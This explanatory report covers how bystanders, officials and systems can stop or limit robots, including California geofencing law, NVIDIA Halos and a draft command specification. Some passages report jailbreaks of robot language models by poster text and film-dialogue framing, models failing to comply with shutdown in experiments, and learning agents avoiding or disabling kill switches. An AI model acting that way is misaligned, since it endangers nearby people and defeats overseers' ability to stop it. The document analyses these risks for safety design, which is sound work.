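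The robot could also require a raised arm. Suppose that somebody nearby happens to raise an arm during one in 50 of the remarks that it mishears, and that it misses one genuine gesture in five:

| What the robot needs before it stops | False stops | Genuine commands it obeys | Share of its stops that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 2 a day | 90% | 4% |
| The word and a raised arm | 1 in 25 days | 72% | 64% |

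The second rule nearly eliminates false stops, but the robot fails to stop for more than a quarter of the people who need it to. Some of them may be unable to raise an arm because they are holding a child or a walking frame. The robot could instead slow down for either signal and stop for both. Someone who can only shout would then at least have more time to reach the button.

People rarely make the crane crews' signal for "stop" by accident, but most passers-by have never seen it and would probably hold up a palm or wave both arms instead. A robot for public places would have to accept such gestures, which makes false stops more likely, or its maker would have to display the crane signal on its body.

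A shout or a wave also isn't addressed to a particular robot, so if three robots are passing the cellar, all of them may slow down. This is usually a minor drawback, since the woman may not have time to work out which one is dangerous.

### Picking out one robot

To send a command by phone, the woman first has to identify the robot. It could broadcast a number and its position, and an app could list the robots nearby. But if two identical robots are two metres apart and her phone's estimate of its own position is off by five metres, the app can't show her which is which. A large number on each robot would help if she can see it. The robot she selects could also flash its lights before she confirms the command, but that takes time. If finding the app, choosing a robot and pressing "stop" take ten seconds, the robot travels nearly 17 metres.

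The phone could save most of that time by sending "slow down" to every robot within a few metres as soon as she opens the app. She would then choose one to stop. Picking the wrong robot would matter less, because the right one would already be moving slowly.

China may soon require humanoid robots to carry an identifying number, since its proposed ethics standard includes a tamper-proof identifier. The industry ministry announced the proposal in December 2026, and the standard still has to be written. Global Times reports that the robots would also have to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on. Bystanders would have to be able to notice that signal, but the report doesn't mention whether they could also read the identifier. An identifier sealed inside the robot would help investigators after an accident but wouldn't let anyone address a command to that particular robot.

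An identifier that the robot transmits also needs protection from copying. Anybody with a suitable radio could record it and rebroadcast it elsewhere, and a "stop" meant for one robot might then go to another. The robot could guard against this by signing each broadcast, as the nurse's handset signs its commands.

A permanent number also creates a privacy problem, because anyone who recorded a delivery robot's number along a street could work out which houses it visits. The robot could instead broadcast a temporary number that changes every few minutes, while its operator kept a record of which robot had used which number. A temporary number would still work for the woman by the cellar, who needs to address the robot for only a few seconds.

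### Reaching the operator

A permanent number is most useful to the police, who may need to find whoever is responsible for a robot. Japan requires the operator's contact details in advance. Kagoshima Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作による通行の届出に関する解釈について* (2023) explains that the person driving a remote-operated robot isn't nearby, so officers need to know beforehand where that person works and how to contact them.

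Officers give their instructions by word of mouth, as Fukui Prefectural Public Safety Commission's *遠隔操作による通行の届出等に関する事務取扱規程* (2023) specifies for instructions to the remote operator. Saitama Prefectural Police's *遠隔操作型小型車の遠隔操作を行う者に対する指示の基準等* limits these instructions to correcting a violation happening in front of the officer. An officer who sees a robot blocking a crossing can tell its operator to move it, but must use another procedure to deal with a company whose robots block crossings every week. According to METI, officers may also stop or move a robot themselves to prevent danger. METI doesn't list a similar power for passers-by, although they can reach the button as easily as an officer can.

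Since 1 July 2026, California has required companies with driverless vehicles on its roads to run a free telephone line for emergency officials. Under the statute that FindLaw reproduces, a remote operator who knows the state of every vehicle must answer within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise a vehicle, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs. All vehicles except heavy trucks also need a two-way voice device, so that an official standing beside one can reach the operator just as quickly.

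If such a rule had applied to the Jersey City robot, the fire crew could have told its operator where to send it. A conversation works well for an unusual request like this, but it is slow. A robot moving at 6 km/h travels 50 metres in 30 seconds, and the official still has to explain the problem.

The line is for officials, who by law include emergency dispatchers, so a passer-by would have to go through a dispatcher to use it. The woman could ring 911 and the dispatcher could ring the company, but the robot would have reached the hatch long before then.

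Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, warns that federal rules might override the voice device requirement because it governs vehicle design, which the federal road safety agency regulates. A state rule requiring every robot to carry a particular receiver for stop commands might face the same objection where the robot counts as a motor vehicle.

### Ordering vehicles out of an area

The same California statute lets an emergency official send a maker a "geofencing message", which directs driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area. The official describes the area by address, junction, coordinates or any other customary method, and states how long the order will initially last. The maker then has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet.

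This is close to the "leave" command missing in Jersey City. The official doesn't have to identify a vehicle or even know that one is nearby, and the time limit means nobody has to remember to reopen the street.

However, a car travelling at 25 mph covers 1.3 km in two minutes, so one that was a kilometre from the fire when the official sent the message could be among the hoses before its maker had to respond. The deadline also applies only to the maker's order, and the statute sets no time by which the vehicles must be gone.

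*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), gives a stricter impression. It says that vehicles inside an "avoidance area" must leave, that no others may enter, and that violations can lead to restriction or suspension of a company's permit. But the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department changed its definition of "avoidance area" after commenters objected that the draft went beyond the statute. The definition now refers to the maker's duty to issue the direction. If a company issued the direction promptly but its cars ignored it, the company could perhaps argue that it had done what the definition requires.

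A vehicle may also be unable to follow an order to leave. Several Waymos had to be towed during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, and the company said their batteries had run out while they were stuck in heavy traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). A better rule for robots would set a deadline for leaving the area and require any robot that can't meet it to report this at once, so that somebody can fetch it.

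The message need not be machine-readable either, because the statute requires only "commonly available communication methods", which could include a telephone call. An official who wants to use the system must first notify each maker, which then has 30 business days to explain how to send it messages. If five makers choose different procedures, a dispatcher has to follow all five during a fire.

Congressman Kevin Mullin wants similar rules for the whole United States, including the two-minute limit. *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026), by the San Francisco advocacy group GrowSF, reports that the city's firefighters had filed at least 31 reports since April 2025, about two a month, of driverless taxis obstructing emergency work. It is hard to say how common the problem is without knowing how many emergencies the taxis passed without trouble, but it clearly isn't confined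 to Jersey City.

GrowSF also describes seven Waymos that drove between cones into active construction lanes on Bay Area freeways in May. California's geofencing rule might not have covered those lanes, because the law defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected, and construction crews plan their closures. A city needs a way to publish its rules for planned closures before the vehicles set off.

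### City rules as data

The Mobility Data Specification (MDS), a free standard from the Open Mobility Foundation, lets a city publish rules about speed limits, parking, road closures and events as files that computers can read. POLIS (2026), a network of European cities and regions, says that more than 200 companies use it in over 1,200 cities. Most of that use probably has little to do with robots, but version 2.0 added support for delivery robots, according to POLIS's *Open Mobility Foundation launches MDS 2.0*. ISO 4448, the draft standard for pavement robots, has a similar aim.

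Suppose a city wants delivery robots to keep to 3 km/h in a market street on Saturdays from nine until two. It publishes a rule that gives the type of restriction, the area, the units, the kinds of vehicle, the day and the times. Levy Electric's *Policy ingestion from cities*, a help page from a supplier of fleet software, shows what happens next:

1. The company's software fetches the city's file and calculates a short fingerprint of its contents.
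2. If the fingerprint is the same as last time, nothing has changed and the software stops there.
3. If it is different, the software checks that the new file has the right format and reads the rules.

The company still has to turn the rule into a limit that its robots obey. Fetching the file at intervals also adds a delay. If the software checks every five minutes, the company sees a new rule two and a half minutes late on average, and a robot at 6 km/h travels 250 metres in that time. This delay is acceptable for a Saturday market that the city announced on Monday, but too long to help the man in the cellar.

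The next version, MDS 2.1, is meant for faster changes. *OMF MDS 2.1 Release Candidate* (Schnuerle, 2026) lists real-time rules and driverless taxis among the additions. A month later, the foundation's board was still reviewing the text, but some cities had already begun to use the new features. *Agenda May 7* (Schnuerle, 2026) mentions presentations by Los Angeles on closing streets to vehicles such as Waymo's for a planned event, and by Seattle on sending zones from its 911 system to driverless taxis.

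Mapping companies and driverless vehicles normally get no notice when a fire engine sets out. The Seattle Department of Transportation is connecting the city's 911 dispatch system to MDS so that connected vehicles can receive the locations of emergency zones in near real time. Dispatchers don't have to call anyone, and every company can read the same message. This would cover the first part of California's two minutes.

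A vehicle that is shown a zone is not necessarily required to avoid it. California imposes a legal duty but has no common message format. Seattle has a common format, which the department describes as providing information rather than orders. Combining the two would give fire crews a single message that every company had to obey. The message would still go to the companies, not directly to the vehicles, so how soon a robot turned round would depend on each company's software.

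## Robots controlled by learned models

A growing number of robots take instructions in ordinary language and generate their own movements. If a nurse tells such a robot "stop, the floor's wet", its software may be able to interpret both the command and the reason for it. But engineers find this software harder to predict than any other part of the robot. A shared command language therefore has to specify whether a stop command goes to this software or bypasses it.

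### From images and instructions to motion

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Its developers train it on recordings of robots at work, usually together with images and text from the web. Suppose the nurse asks a robot to fetch a jug of water from a trolley:

1. The model converts the camera images, her words and the positions of the robot's joints into numbers that it can process together.
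2. It produces a "chunk", a short sequence of movements, such as reaching towards the jug. In π0.5, a general-purpose model that Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson discuss, a separate part of the network generates the chunk. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several rounds until they form a usable movement.
3. A conventional controller makes the motors follow the chunk, correcting them many times a second.
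4. The cameras take new images, and the model produces the next chunk.

A stop command can enter at step 1, as another instruction for the model to interpret, or at step 3, as a signal to a separate controller beneath the model.

An instruction may take effect too late. If each chunk covers one second and the nurse speaks just after a chunk starts, the robot carries on for nearly a second before the next chunk can reflect her command. At 1.5 metres per second, it travels almost 1.5 metres before responding.

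The model may also misinterpret the instruction, or something else may override it. Alt and colleagues describe trials with real robots in which text on posters and bags bypassed the robots' language-based safety mechanisms. The attacks worked in varied lighting and from different distances and angles. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes a case in which researchers got a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting their instructions as film dialogue. Language models have also sometimes failed to comply with shutdown instructions in experiments. These findings don't show how often a robot would ignore a nurse, but a safety function needs a known failure rate, and there is no accepted way to calculate one for a model that interprets speech.

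### A stop command beneath the model

A separate controller could carry out the nurse's command without the model's help. It would need four things:

- **A monitor.** A small safety-rated computer checks the command and stores the lowest speed limit in force. It gets the robot's actual speed from sensors on the wheels and joints, so it doesn't depend on the model's estimate.
- **A speed cap.** If a chunk would move the gripper at one metre per second and the limit is 0.25, the controller follows the same path four times as slowly. Limiting each joint separately could bend the path and knock the jug off the trolley.
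- **A path to the drives.** Every movement has to pass through the controller, so the model has no other way to reach the motors. If the robot still exceeds the limit, the monitor stops it by a second route, such as the stop inputs on the motor drives. On a walking robot, this route has to include the balance software.
- **A report to the model.** If the model doesn't know about the stop, the next images show the arm short of where the chunk should have taken it. The model might respond with a larger movement, and the robot could lurch when somebody releases it. The controller should therefore discard the unfinished chunk and tell the model that an outside command has stopped the robot. After the release, the model starts again from new images.

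### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

In June 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software that keeps safety functions separate from a robot's AI (NVIDIA, 2026). Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, was the first company to use parts of it.

NVIDIA's computer module contains a "safety island" with its own power, clocks and connections, physically isolated from the processors that run the AI. NVIDIA says one version of the software also puts the AI and the safety functions in separate partitions with different operating systems. If the model crashes, the stop function can keep working. NVIDIA calls the island "SIL 3 capable", but that claim doesn't cover a complete robot.

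Another part of Halos uses cameras in the building to see round obstacles that block the robot's own view. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* includes a preview in which these cameras track the distance between a person and a Digit robot:

| Distance | Command | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 m | NORMAL | Normal operation |
| 1–2 m | REDUCE | Slow down |
| Less than 1 m | STOP | Emergency stop |

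This command set is close to the vocabulary a shared language would need. The receiving program checks the commands every 100 milliseconds and applies the strictest, so a "normal" can't cancel a "stop" that arrives in the same interval. But the packet has no field for a speed limit, so "reduce" could mean a different speed on each robot. The packet also has a check code to detect accidental errors, but no signature to prove who sent it.

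The name "emergency stop" is also misleading, because the function is closer to what industrial standards call a protective stop. The system signals normal operation again once the person is more than two metres away, without waiting for anyone to reset the robot.

The distances may also be too short. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers the last metre in about 0.6 seconds, but the Siemens engineers' humanoid took up to 1.3 seconds to stop after losing contact. One metre might be enough for Digit, which is a different robot and would already have slowed down, but only tests of its stopping time could confirm this.

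The settings for a lost connection are a more serious weakness. The receiver expects a regular "heartbeat" message that shows the link is working. It counts the first missed heartbeat after five seconds and each further one after another 5.5. By default it reports a fault after ten misses, which takes nearly a minute. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel about 80 metres in that time. IEC 62745 recommends waiting no more than half a second. NVIDIA's example commands extend the wait to about nine minutes, though the guide advises against this outside demonstrations. The program in the preview only simulates the robot's response, so a company adapting it for a real robot would have to choose a much shorter limit.

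Halos handles release more carefully. According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the decision software holds a safe state after certain faults, such as the failure of every camera. It repeats its safety command until it receives a release request, which it refuses if any fault remains. Restoring a lost connection is not enough to end the safe state. However, the receiving program automatically sends a release request when it starts. If the fault has cleared, restarting the program could therefore end the safe state without anyone inspecting the robot.

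NVIDIA's main example, an automated forklift, also includes a command that a shared language should leave out. The system switches off one of the forklift's safety functions when the forklift is in a trailer and the cameras detect nobody inside or near the entrance. The software counts people as they cross a virtual line into and out of the trailer, so if the cameras miss somebody going in, the count may be zero while that person is still inside. According to NVIDIA's *Robot Safety*, the testing company TÜV Rheinland successfully inspected this safety concept. The inspection is useful evidence for a trailer that one company has equipped and measured, but a shared language should let third parties only tighten a robot's restrictions.

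Halos also does not give each command the same meaning in every building. NVIDIA's *Safety Decision Maker (SDM)* explains that whoever installs the system writes the decision rules for that site. Other suppliers are already building on Halos. The Robot Report's *FORT and NVIDIA launch AI-driven Outside-In Safety blueprint* (2026) describes one supplier's system, which combines the building cameras with remote control by people. The article gives no test results, and NVIDIA's *Deployment Overview*, which documents an earlier version of Halos, describes a complete control loop only with a simulated forklift.

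### A monitor that watches the work area

Huang and colleagues give more test results for their two-computer prototype, which divides a robot's work area into three zones. A person in the stop zone triggers a category 1 stop, a person in the warning zone makes the robot slow down, and otherwise the robot may run at full speed.

The researchers used a large language model only during design, to turn the text of ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related controls, into a distance rule for engineers to check. While the robot is working, an ordinary program applies the rule, and the language model can't change it. The measured distance still comes from a neural network that detects people in the camera images.

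That network took about 25 milliseconds per image on average, which was most of the system's delay. Getting the image took another 7 to 8 milliseconds. Calculating positions and applying the rule took 2 to 3 milliseconds with one worker and nearly 7 with several.

The researchers also caused four kinds of fault:

| Fault | Time to detect it | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| One computer stops sending its regular signal | 52 ms | 40 s |
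| The AI processor hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| The supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| A camera fails | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

One computer takes 40 seconds to restart, and the other continues to watch the area during that time. It has no backup until the restart finishes, so a second fault could leave the area unmonitored. Huang and colleagues claim only to handle one fault at a time and don't claim that the system meets certification requirements.

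A larger gap is that they report how quickly the system responds but not how often it fails to detect a person. Even a monitor that responds in 40 milliseconds can't protect someone it doesn't detect. They tested the system with one worker in clear view, with a partly hidden worker and with several workers, so they could also have counted the misses.

The nurse's command would avoid this problem because she has already noticed the danger. Her "stop" could go straight to the program that controls the robot's speed, without a neural network having to recognise anything. The monitor would still be useful when nobody is there to press a button.

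### What the model can add

A separate controller can stop a robot, but it may not be able to tell whether the robot is in a good place to stop. Suppose a robot is passing a bowl of hot soup over a patient's bed when the nurse says "stop". If the arm freezes, the soup stays above the patient. A model that can interpret the command could have the robot put the bowl on the bedside table first. It could also have the robot drive two metres further to avoid blocking a doorway, or tell the nurse why it needs a few more seconds.

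Alexander Robey, first author of a robot safety paper described by Penn Engineering, says shutting down at predefined limits was often enough in the past because engineers could anticipate most risks. He and his colleagues want safety checks at several stages of the system, explicit rules for the model, and training data that teaches it which actions are unsafe. George Pappas, the senior author, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine over a mug but not over someone's hand, and a speed limit would apply equally to both.

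Models are not yet dependable enough to make these decisions alone. Alt and colleagues cite research in which models identified a risk in the abstract but failed to act safely in a particular situation. On IS-Bench, a test of safety in household tasks, models were safer when made to reason about safety before acting, but they were also substantially less capable. Software for spotting unusual objects and dangerous behaviour also proved unreliable in tests by Huang and colleagues. They scored it by how often it ranked a randomly chosen abnormal case as more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The averages were 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, and on one set of objects the score was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

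The best arrangement is therefore to send the command to both and give the controller the final say:

| Stage | Separate controller | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The command arrives | Caps the speed immediately | Receives the command and the deadline |
| Before the deadline | Enforces the cap | May put down a load or move to a better place |
| At the deadline | Stops the robot | Can't prevent the stop |
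| After the stop | Keeps the robot still until an authorised release | Plans again from new images once released |

The model may also slow or stop the robot without a command, for example when somebody cries out, but it must not raise the controller's speed limit or end a stop. If the model fails completely, the robot still stops, though perhaps in an awkward place.

A robot that is supporting a patient needs more time to stop than a fixed deadline allows. But if the model alone could extend the deadline, a model that misclassified a laundry bag as a patient could delay the stop. The controller should allow extra time only if a measurement, such as the weight on the robot's arms, supports the extension, and the robot's maker should set an upper limit.

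If the robot has trapped someone's hand, letting the model move to a "better place" before stopping could make the injury worse. The emergency stop button on the robot's body should therefore start the fastest stop that is safe for that machine, without giving the model extra time.

### What a robot learns from being stopped

Some robots learn by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and increasingly repeats those that earn more reward. Stopping such a robot can change what it learns. If a delivery robot earns a reward for each delivery and nurses often stop it in one corridor, it may learn to avoid that corridor or the nurses themselves. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) lists worse possibilities: disabling the kill switch, keeping the operator from using it, or disabling the operator. The robot need not be hostile to do any of these, because each lets it continue earning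 reward.

In their 2016 "big red button" study, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong asked how to design agents that, in the words of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". They called this property safe interruptibility and showed that some learning methods already have it under certain conditions.

The difference comes from how a method estimates the value of an action. Suppose a robot has just entered the corridor. Q-learning, a common method, estimates the value of that choice as

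*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*)

where *r* is the immediate reward, *γ* is the weight given to later rewards, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*) is the estimated value of taking action *a* in the new situation *s*′. The formula uses the best action available next, even if the robot does something else. Sarsa, a related method, uses the action *a*′ that the robot actually takes:

*r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′)

Suppose driving on is worth 10, waiting is worth 4 because the delivery arrives late, and a detour round the corridor is worth 8. Here *r* is 0 and *γ* is 1. If nurses make the robot wait half the time, the corridor's estimated value under Sarsa is 7 on average, so the robot learns to take the detour. Under Q-learning the estimate is still 10, so the robot keeps using the corridor.

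This result depends on how the robot records the stop. *AI Safety Gridworlds* explains that the solution replaces the robot's action with another one rather than holding the robot in the same state. If the controller blocks the motors without reporting it to the learning software, the software records driving on as the robot's action and no progress as the result. Even Q-learning may then learn that the corridor is a bad route. The controller's report to the model therefore matters for learning as well as for a smooth restart.

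The mathematical guarantee also has a condition that would be unacceptable for a safety function. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states the rule for an interruption at time *t* as follows:

- With probability *I* · *θ*ₜ, the robot follows the interruption policy, such as "wait".
- Otherwise, it follows its ordinary policy.

Here *I* indicates whether an interruption applies, and *θ*ₜ rises towards 1 over time, starting lower so that interruptions can't permanently prevent the robot from trying some actions. But if *θ*ₜ were 0.99, the robot would ignore one stop command in a hundred. A safety controller has to obey every stop command, even if the robot then never learns the best route through a corridor where people always stop it.

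Two later papers extended the problem. The 2017 paper on multi-agent learning considers groups of robots that people can interrupt separately, where stopping one may change what the whole group learns. *Enter the Matrix* proposes switching an interrupted robot's learning software to a simulation in which it seems to keep working and earning reward. This removes the incentive to avoid the stop, but a hospital would be hard to simulate convincingly, and the software would have to be switched back to the real situation before the robot moved again.

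Many vision-language-action models learn mainly from recordings and don't change while in use, so they don't learn from a single stop. But the maker may use recordings from its robots to train the next version. If those recordings don't mark which stops were commanded from outside, the new model could learn to hesitate in the same places. The hesitation could also spread to other machines, because makers often train one model on data from several kinds of robot.

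Making robots indifferent to being stopped also has a drawback, because they won't learn to avoid places where people keep stopping them. If nurses stop robots in a corridor every morning because cleaners are mopping it, the robots should take another route. The hospital can give the robots the corridor's closing times, which is safer than letting them infer a reason from the stops.

### Stopping a whole fleet

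If a new version of a model turns out to be dangerous, its maker may need to stop every robot that uses it. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research laboratory for robot safety, argue that this could be much harder than withdrawing a chatbot, because someone may have to visit robots in many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent connection to every robot would let the maker act faster, but it would create security risks and serious privacy concerns.

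Visiting every site to stop the robots could be slow. If a maker has robots at 1,000 sites and 25 technicians who can each visit four sites a day, stopping them all would take about ten days. A permanent connection might let the maker stop them in seconds, but an intruder could then stop the fleet just as quickly, or perhaps take control of it. The connection might also carry camera images from wards and bedrooms.

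As a compromise, each robot could contact its maker once a day, send no images, and receive a signed permission to work for the next 24 hours. If the maker withheld the permission, every robot would stop within a day. That is too slow for an immediate danger but much faster than ten days of visits. A long failure of the maker's server could still halt robots that hospitals depend on.

People at each site could act sooner if the robots accepted a shared stop command. The maker would warn its customers, and a hospital's building system would stop the robots over the hospital's own network. An attacker who broke into that system could stop only that hospital's robots. Somebody at every site would still have to receive the warning and act on it, which is least likely in private homes.

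Alt and colleagues also warn that advanced robots might remove safety devices from their own bodies. This is more speculative than the problem of reaching a fleet, but designers can easily allow for it. If the motors run only while they receive a regular signal from the safety controller, disconnecting the controller stops the robot. If the robot could forge that signal, designers would need a stronger defence, such as an authenticated link between the controller and the drives.

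## A draft specification, worked through

The draft specification below is an illustration assembled from existing practice. No standards body has reviewed or adopted it, and its numbers are only examples. It is useful mainly for showing which details a real standard would have to settle.

### Motions, states or limits

Suppose a cleaner wants a linen cart to slow down as it passes her. Her command could describe a movement for the cart to make, a state for it to enter, or a limit for it to keep to. Engineers already use all three kinds of language, though not for commands from bystanders.

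*The Canonical Robot Command Language (CRCL)* (Proctor, Balakirsky and colleagues, 2016) presents a language of motion commands from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A program tells the robot to move to a position or close its gripper, and the robot's controller carries out the command and reports back. Most of the commands work regardless of how the robot's joints are arranged. NIST documents each command's exact meaning in the formal definition, and anyone who implements the language must keep to it. Proctor and colleagues wanted manufacturers to be able to move a job from one vendor's robot to another's.

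However, whoever sends motion commands has to know what the robot is doing. Michaloski, Schlenoff and colleagues (2022), in *Agile Robotic Planning with Gwendolen*, used CRCL to make a simulated arm move gears from supply trays into kits. To place one gear, their program sets the speeds and units, moves the arm above the slot, lowers it, opens the gripper and pulls back. It waits for the robot to acknowledge each command before sending the next. The cleaner couldn't take over such a sequence halfway. The researchers also made the planning program pause when a simulated person came too close, but found no guarantee of how quickly it would respond.

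Robot makers' motion languages include stop commands, but they work differently. ABB's *Enum StopMode* (2025) lets the programmer stop a program immediately, after the current instruction or at the end of the current cycle. Doosan Robotics' *CDRFLEx.stop* offers several types of stop, with a quick one as the default. Mecademic's *ClearMotion* slows the robot to a halt and deletes the rest of its planned movement.

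A shared interface can hide such differences but make users dependent on a particular network or supplier. *Planning Method for Skill-Based Control of Robots Using a PLC* (2026) describes the Standard Robot Command Interface, which lets factory controllers command robots from different makers. The interface works only on PROFINET networks, and Siemens is the only controller maker that supports it. A safety language should therefore define its commands separately from the network that carries them.

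The second approach names the states a machine can be in. In PackML, a model that originated with packaging machines, a machine becomes "Held" when something inside it needs attention, such as a low supply of material. It becomes "Suspended" when the cause lies outside, such as a blockage further down the line. According to the OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType*, a machine in either state makes no product but may "dry-cycle", running through its movements with nothing in it. Production has paused, but a cleaner with her arm near the machine could not treat it as stopped, because it may still be moving. Beckhoff, which makes industrial controllers, lists "Stop" and "Abort" as further commands, so she would also have to choose among four ways of interrupting the machine.

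A machine can also be in only one of these states at a time. Suppose a cart is Suspended because the lift is full, and a nurse then wants to hold it. The 2015 edition of PackML has no direct route from Suspended to Held, so the OPC Foundation added one as an extension. Using that route would put the cart in Held, with nothing in its state to show that the lift was still full. If she hadn't held it, the cart would typically have set off by itself once the lift was free. The available states also depend on the machine's mode. According to the OPC Foundation's *Standard Modes*, maintenance mode has no Suspended state.

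The third approach sets limits. Adam, Larsen and colleagues (2016) designed a language in which programmers write safety rules separately from the robot's main program. Each rule concerns something observable from outside the software, and triggers a corrective action if the robot breaks it. In experiments, the rules worked on existing robot software. A related language, DeROS, stops a robot that breaks a rule, such as by coming too close to a person. *ROSSMARie* extends DeROS to let the robot recover without human help, because strict rules can keep it from doing its job. Automatic recovery may be reasonable when the robot's own programmer wrote the rule, but a robot should not restart on its own after a nurse has stopped it.

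A limit suits third parties best. The cleaner doesn't need to know where the cart is going or which program it is running, and anyone with a measuring instrument can check whether the cart obeyed. The draft therefore uses limits, with acknowledgements similar to those in motion languages.

### Four commands

The draft has three commands that restrict a robot and one that lifts a restriction:

| Command | What the sender specifies | What the robot does | What it may do instead |
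|---|---|---|---|
| Limit speed | Highest speed, deadline, duration | Keeps its fastest-moving part at or below that speed, relative to the floor | Stands still if it can't move that slowly |
| Hold position | Deadline, duration | Brings every part to a standstill and keeps it there | Finishes a movement that would be dangerous to interrupt, and reports how long this will take |
| Reach safe state | Deadline, duration | Goes to the safe state its maker has declared and stays there | Arrives late, or waits if another restriction blocks the way, and reports the reason |
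| Release | The restriction to lift, proof of authority | Lifts that restriction and no other | Refuses if the sender lacks authority or a fault remains |

The deadline runs from the moment the robot receives the message, so the robot and the handset don't need synchronised clocks. To work out the longest the robot could take to comply, the sender has to add the longest delay on the link to the deadline. If the message gives no deadline, the robot has two seconds. Release needs no deadline, because waiting a little longer before moving again does no harm.

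The duration also runs from when the robot first receives the message. In line with the earlier rules on authority, only an identified sender can impose a restriction that lasts until somebody releases it, so a stranger's restriction lapses by itself.

"Hold position" does not specify whether the motors have power. CRTK, a shared interface for research robots, has separate states for powered and unpowered motors. If "hold" meant the unpowered state, a humanoid would fall over. A balancing robot also sways a little, so the draft allows each part to move up to 5 cm from where it stopped. Because a humanoid can't balance forever, it must sit down before its battery runs out, even during a hold, and must report this movement before it begins.

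A "limit speed" message might look like this:

```json
{
  "version": "1.0",
  "command": "limitSpeed",
  "restrictionId": "F1",
  "target": "ward4/corridor",
  "maxSpeedMmPerS": 250,
  "deadlineMs": 2000,
  "durationS": 600,
  "sender": "ward4/fire-panel",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

In practice, a long random number would replace "F1". Each numerical field's name includes its unit because, without it, one maker might read 250 as millimetres per second and another as centimetres per second. The second maker's cart would then treat the limit as 2.5 metres per second and never slow down.

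The robot's replies must distinguish receiving a command from carrying it out. Planar Motor's *Stop XBot Motion* describes a stop command with separate signals for acknowledged, busy, done, aborted and error. The draft uses five replies: "received", "achieved", "late" (with the time still needed), "blocked" (with the restriction responsible) and "refused" (with a reason). Each would have a permanent number as well as a name, as Mecademic's replies do.

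If Mecademic's robot is not activated, it answers its command with an error code. That reply doesn't help a third party, because somebody may activate the robot a moment later. Under the draft, a robot that is switched on but idle stores the restriction and reports "achieved", so it can't drive off when it gets its next job. The restriction stays in force after a restart.

### Combining restrictions

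Several people and systems may restrict the same robot. If their limits are *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, and the robot's own maximum is *v*ₘₐₓ, the limit that applies is

*V* = min(*v*ₘₐₓ, *v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*ₙ)

When several limits apply, the robot keeps to the lowest, which also keeps it within the others. VDA 5050 uses the same rule for overlapping speed zones. "Hold position" counts as a limit of zero. "Reach safe state" allows only the movements that lead to that state, and counts as a limit of zero once the robot has reached it.

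Three properties of a minimum make this rule robust on an unreliable network:

- The order doesn't matter: min(*a*, *b*) = min(*b*, *a*).
- The grouping doesn't matter: min(*a*, min(*b*, *c*)) = min(min(*a*, *b*), *c*).
- Repeats don't matter: min(*a*, *a*) = *a*.

Suppose the building system limits a cart to 1 metre per second and a nurse then limits it to 0.25. The cart still ends up with a limit of 0.25 if the network delivers the messages in the wrong order or delivers the first one three times. If each new message replaced the previous one, a delayed copy of the building's message would speed the cart up as it passed her.

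The rule can't make up for a message that never arrives, and a late message still takes effect late. A repeated message must also not restart the duration, because a faulty router could otherwise keep a restriction in force for hours. To extend a restriction, the sender issues a new one with a new identifier before the old one ends.

### Why a release must name its restriction

A release can raise the limit, so the argument from the minimum doesn't apply to it. Suppose the building system sends a limit and then a general "release". A second later, the nurse sends "hold position". If the general release reaches the cart last, it lifts the nurse's hold, even though the building system sent it before she pressed anything.

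The Robot Operating System (ROS), open-source software used in many robots, has an even weaker release. Under its *industrial_msgs/StopMotion Service* (2022), a stop ends when a program calls the start command or sends a new movement. A nurse could stop a cart, and a navigation program with no record of her command could set it moving again by sending the next part of the route.

In the draft, each release therefore names one restriction. The robot keeps two lists, one of every restriction it has received and one of every restriction that has ended, through expiry or a valid release. The active restrictions are those on the first list but not the second:

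active = received − ended

Both lists only grow. A given set of messages leaves the robot with the same active restrictions, whatever order they arrive in. An old copy of a released restriction can't reactivate it, because its identifier is already on the second list. If a release arrives before the restriction it names, the robot can store the release and check its authority when the restriction arrives.

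The lists need little memory. A 128-bit identifier takes 16 bytes, so a robot that received 1,000 restrictions a year would add about 16 kilobytes to each list. It could keep the identifiers for its whole working life.

Naming the restriction in each release solves the ordering problem but doesn't prevent forgery, so every release also needs proof of the sender's authority. A lost release is less serious than a forged one, because the robot stays restricted until somebody sends the release again.

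### The speed requirement in temporal logic

"Slow down within two seconds" sounds clear, but a programmer could satisfy those words with a robot that slows for an instant and then speeds up again. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, can rule this out. For restriction *i*, with limit *v*ᵢ and a deadline of *T* seconds, the requirement is

G ( *r*ᵢ → F[0,*T*] ( (*s* ≤ *v*ᵢ) W *e*ᵢ ) )

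The symbols mean:

- G: at every moment, the following holds
- *r*ᵢ: the robot receives restriction *i* for the first time
- →: if the statement on the left is true, so is the one on the right
- F[0,*T*]: at some moment within the next *T* seconds
- *s*: the speed of the robot's fastest-moving part, relative to the floor
- W: the statement on the left stays true until the one on the right becomes true, or for ever if it never does
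- *e*ᵢ: the restriction has ended, through release or expiry

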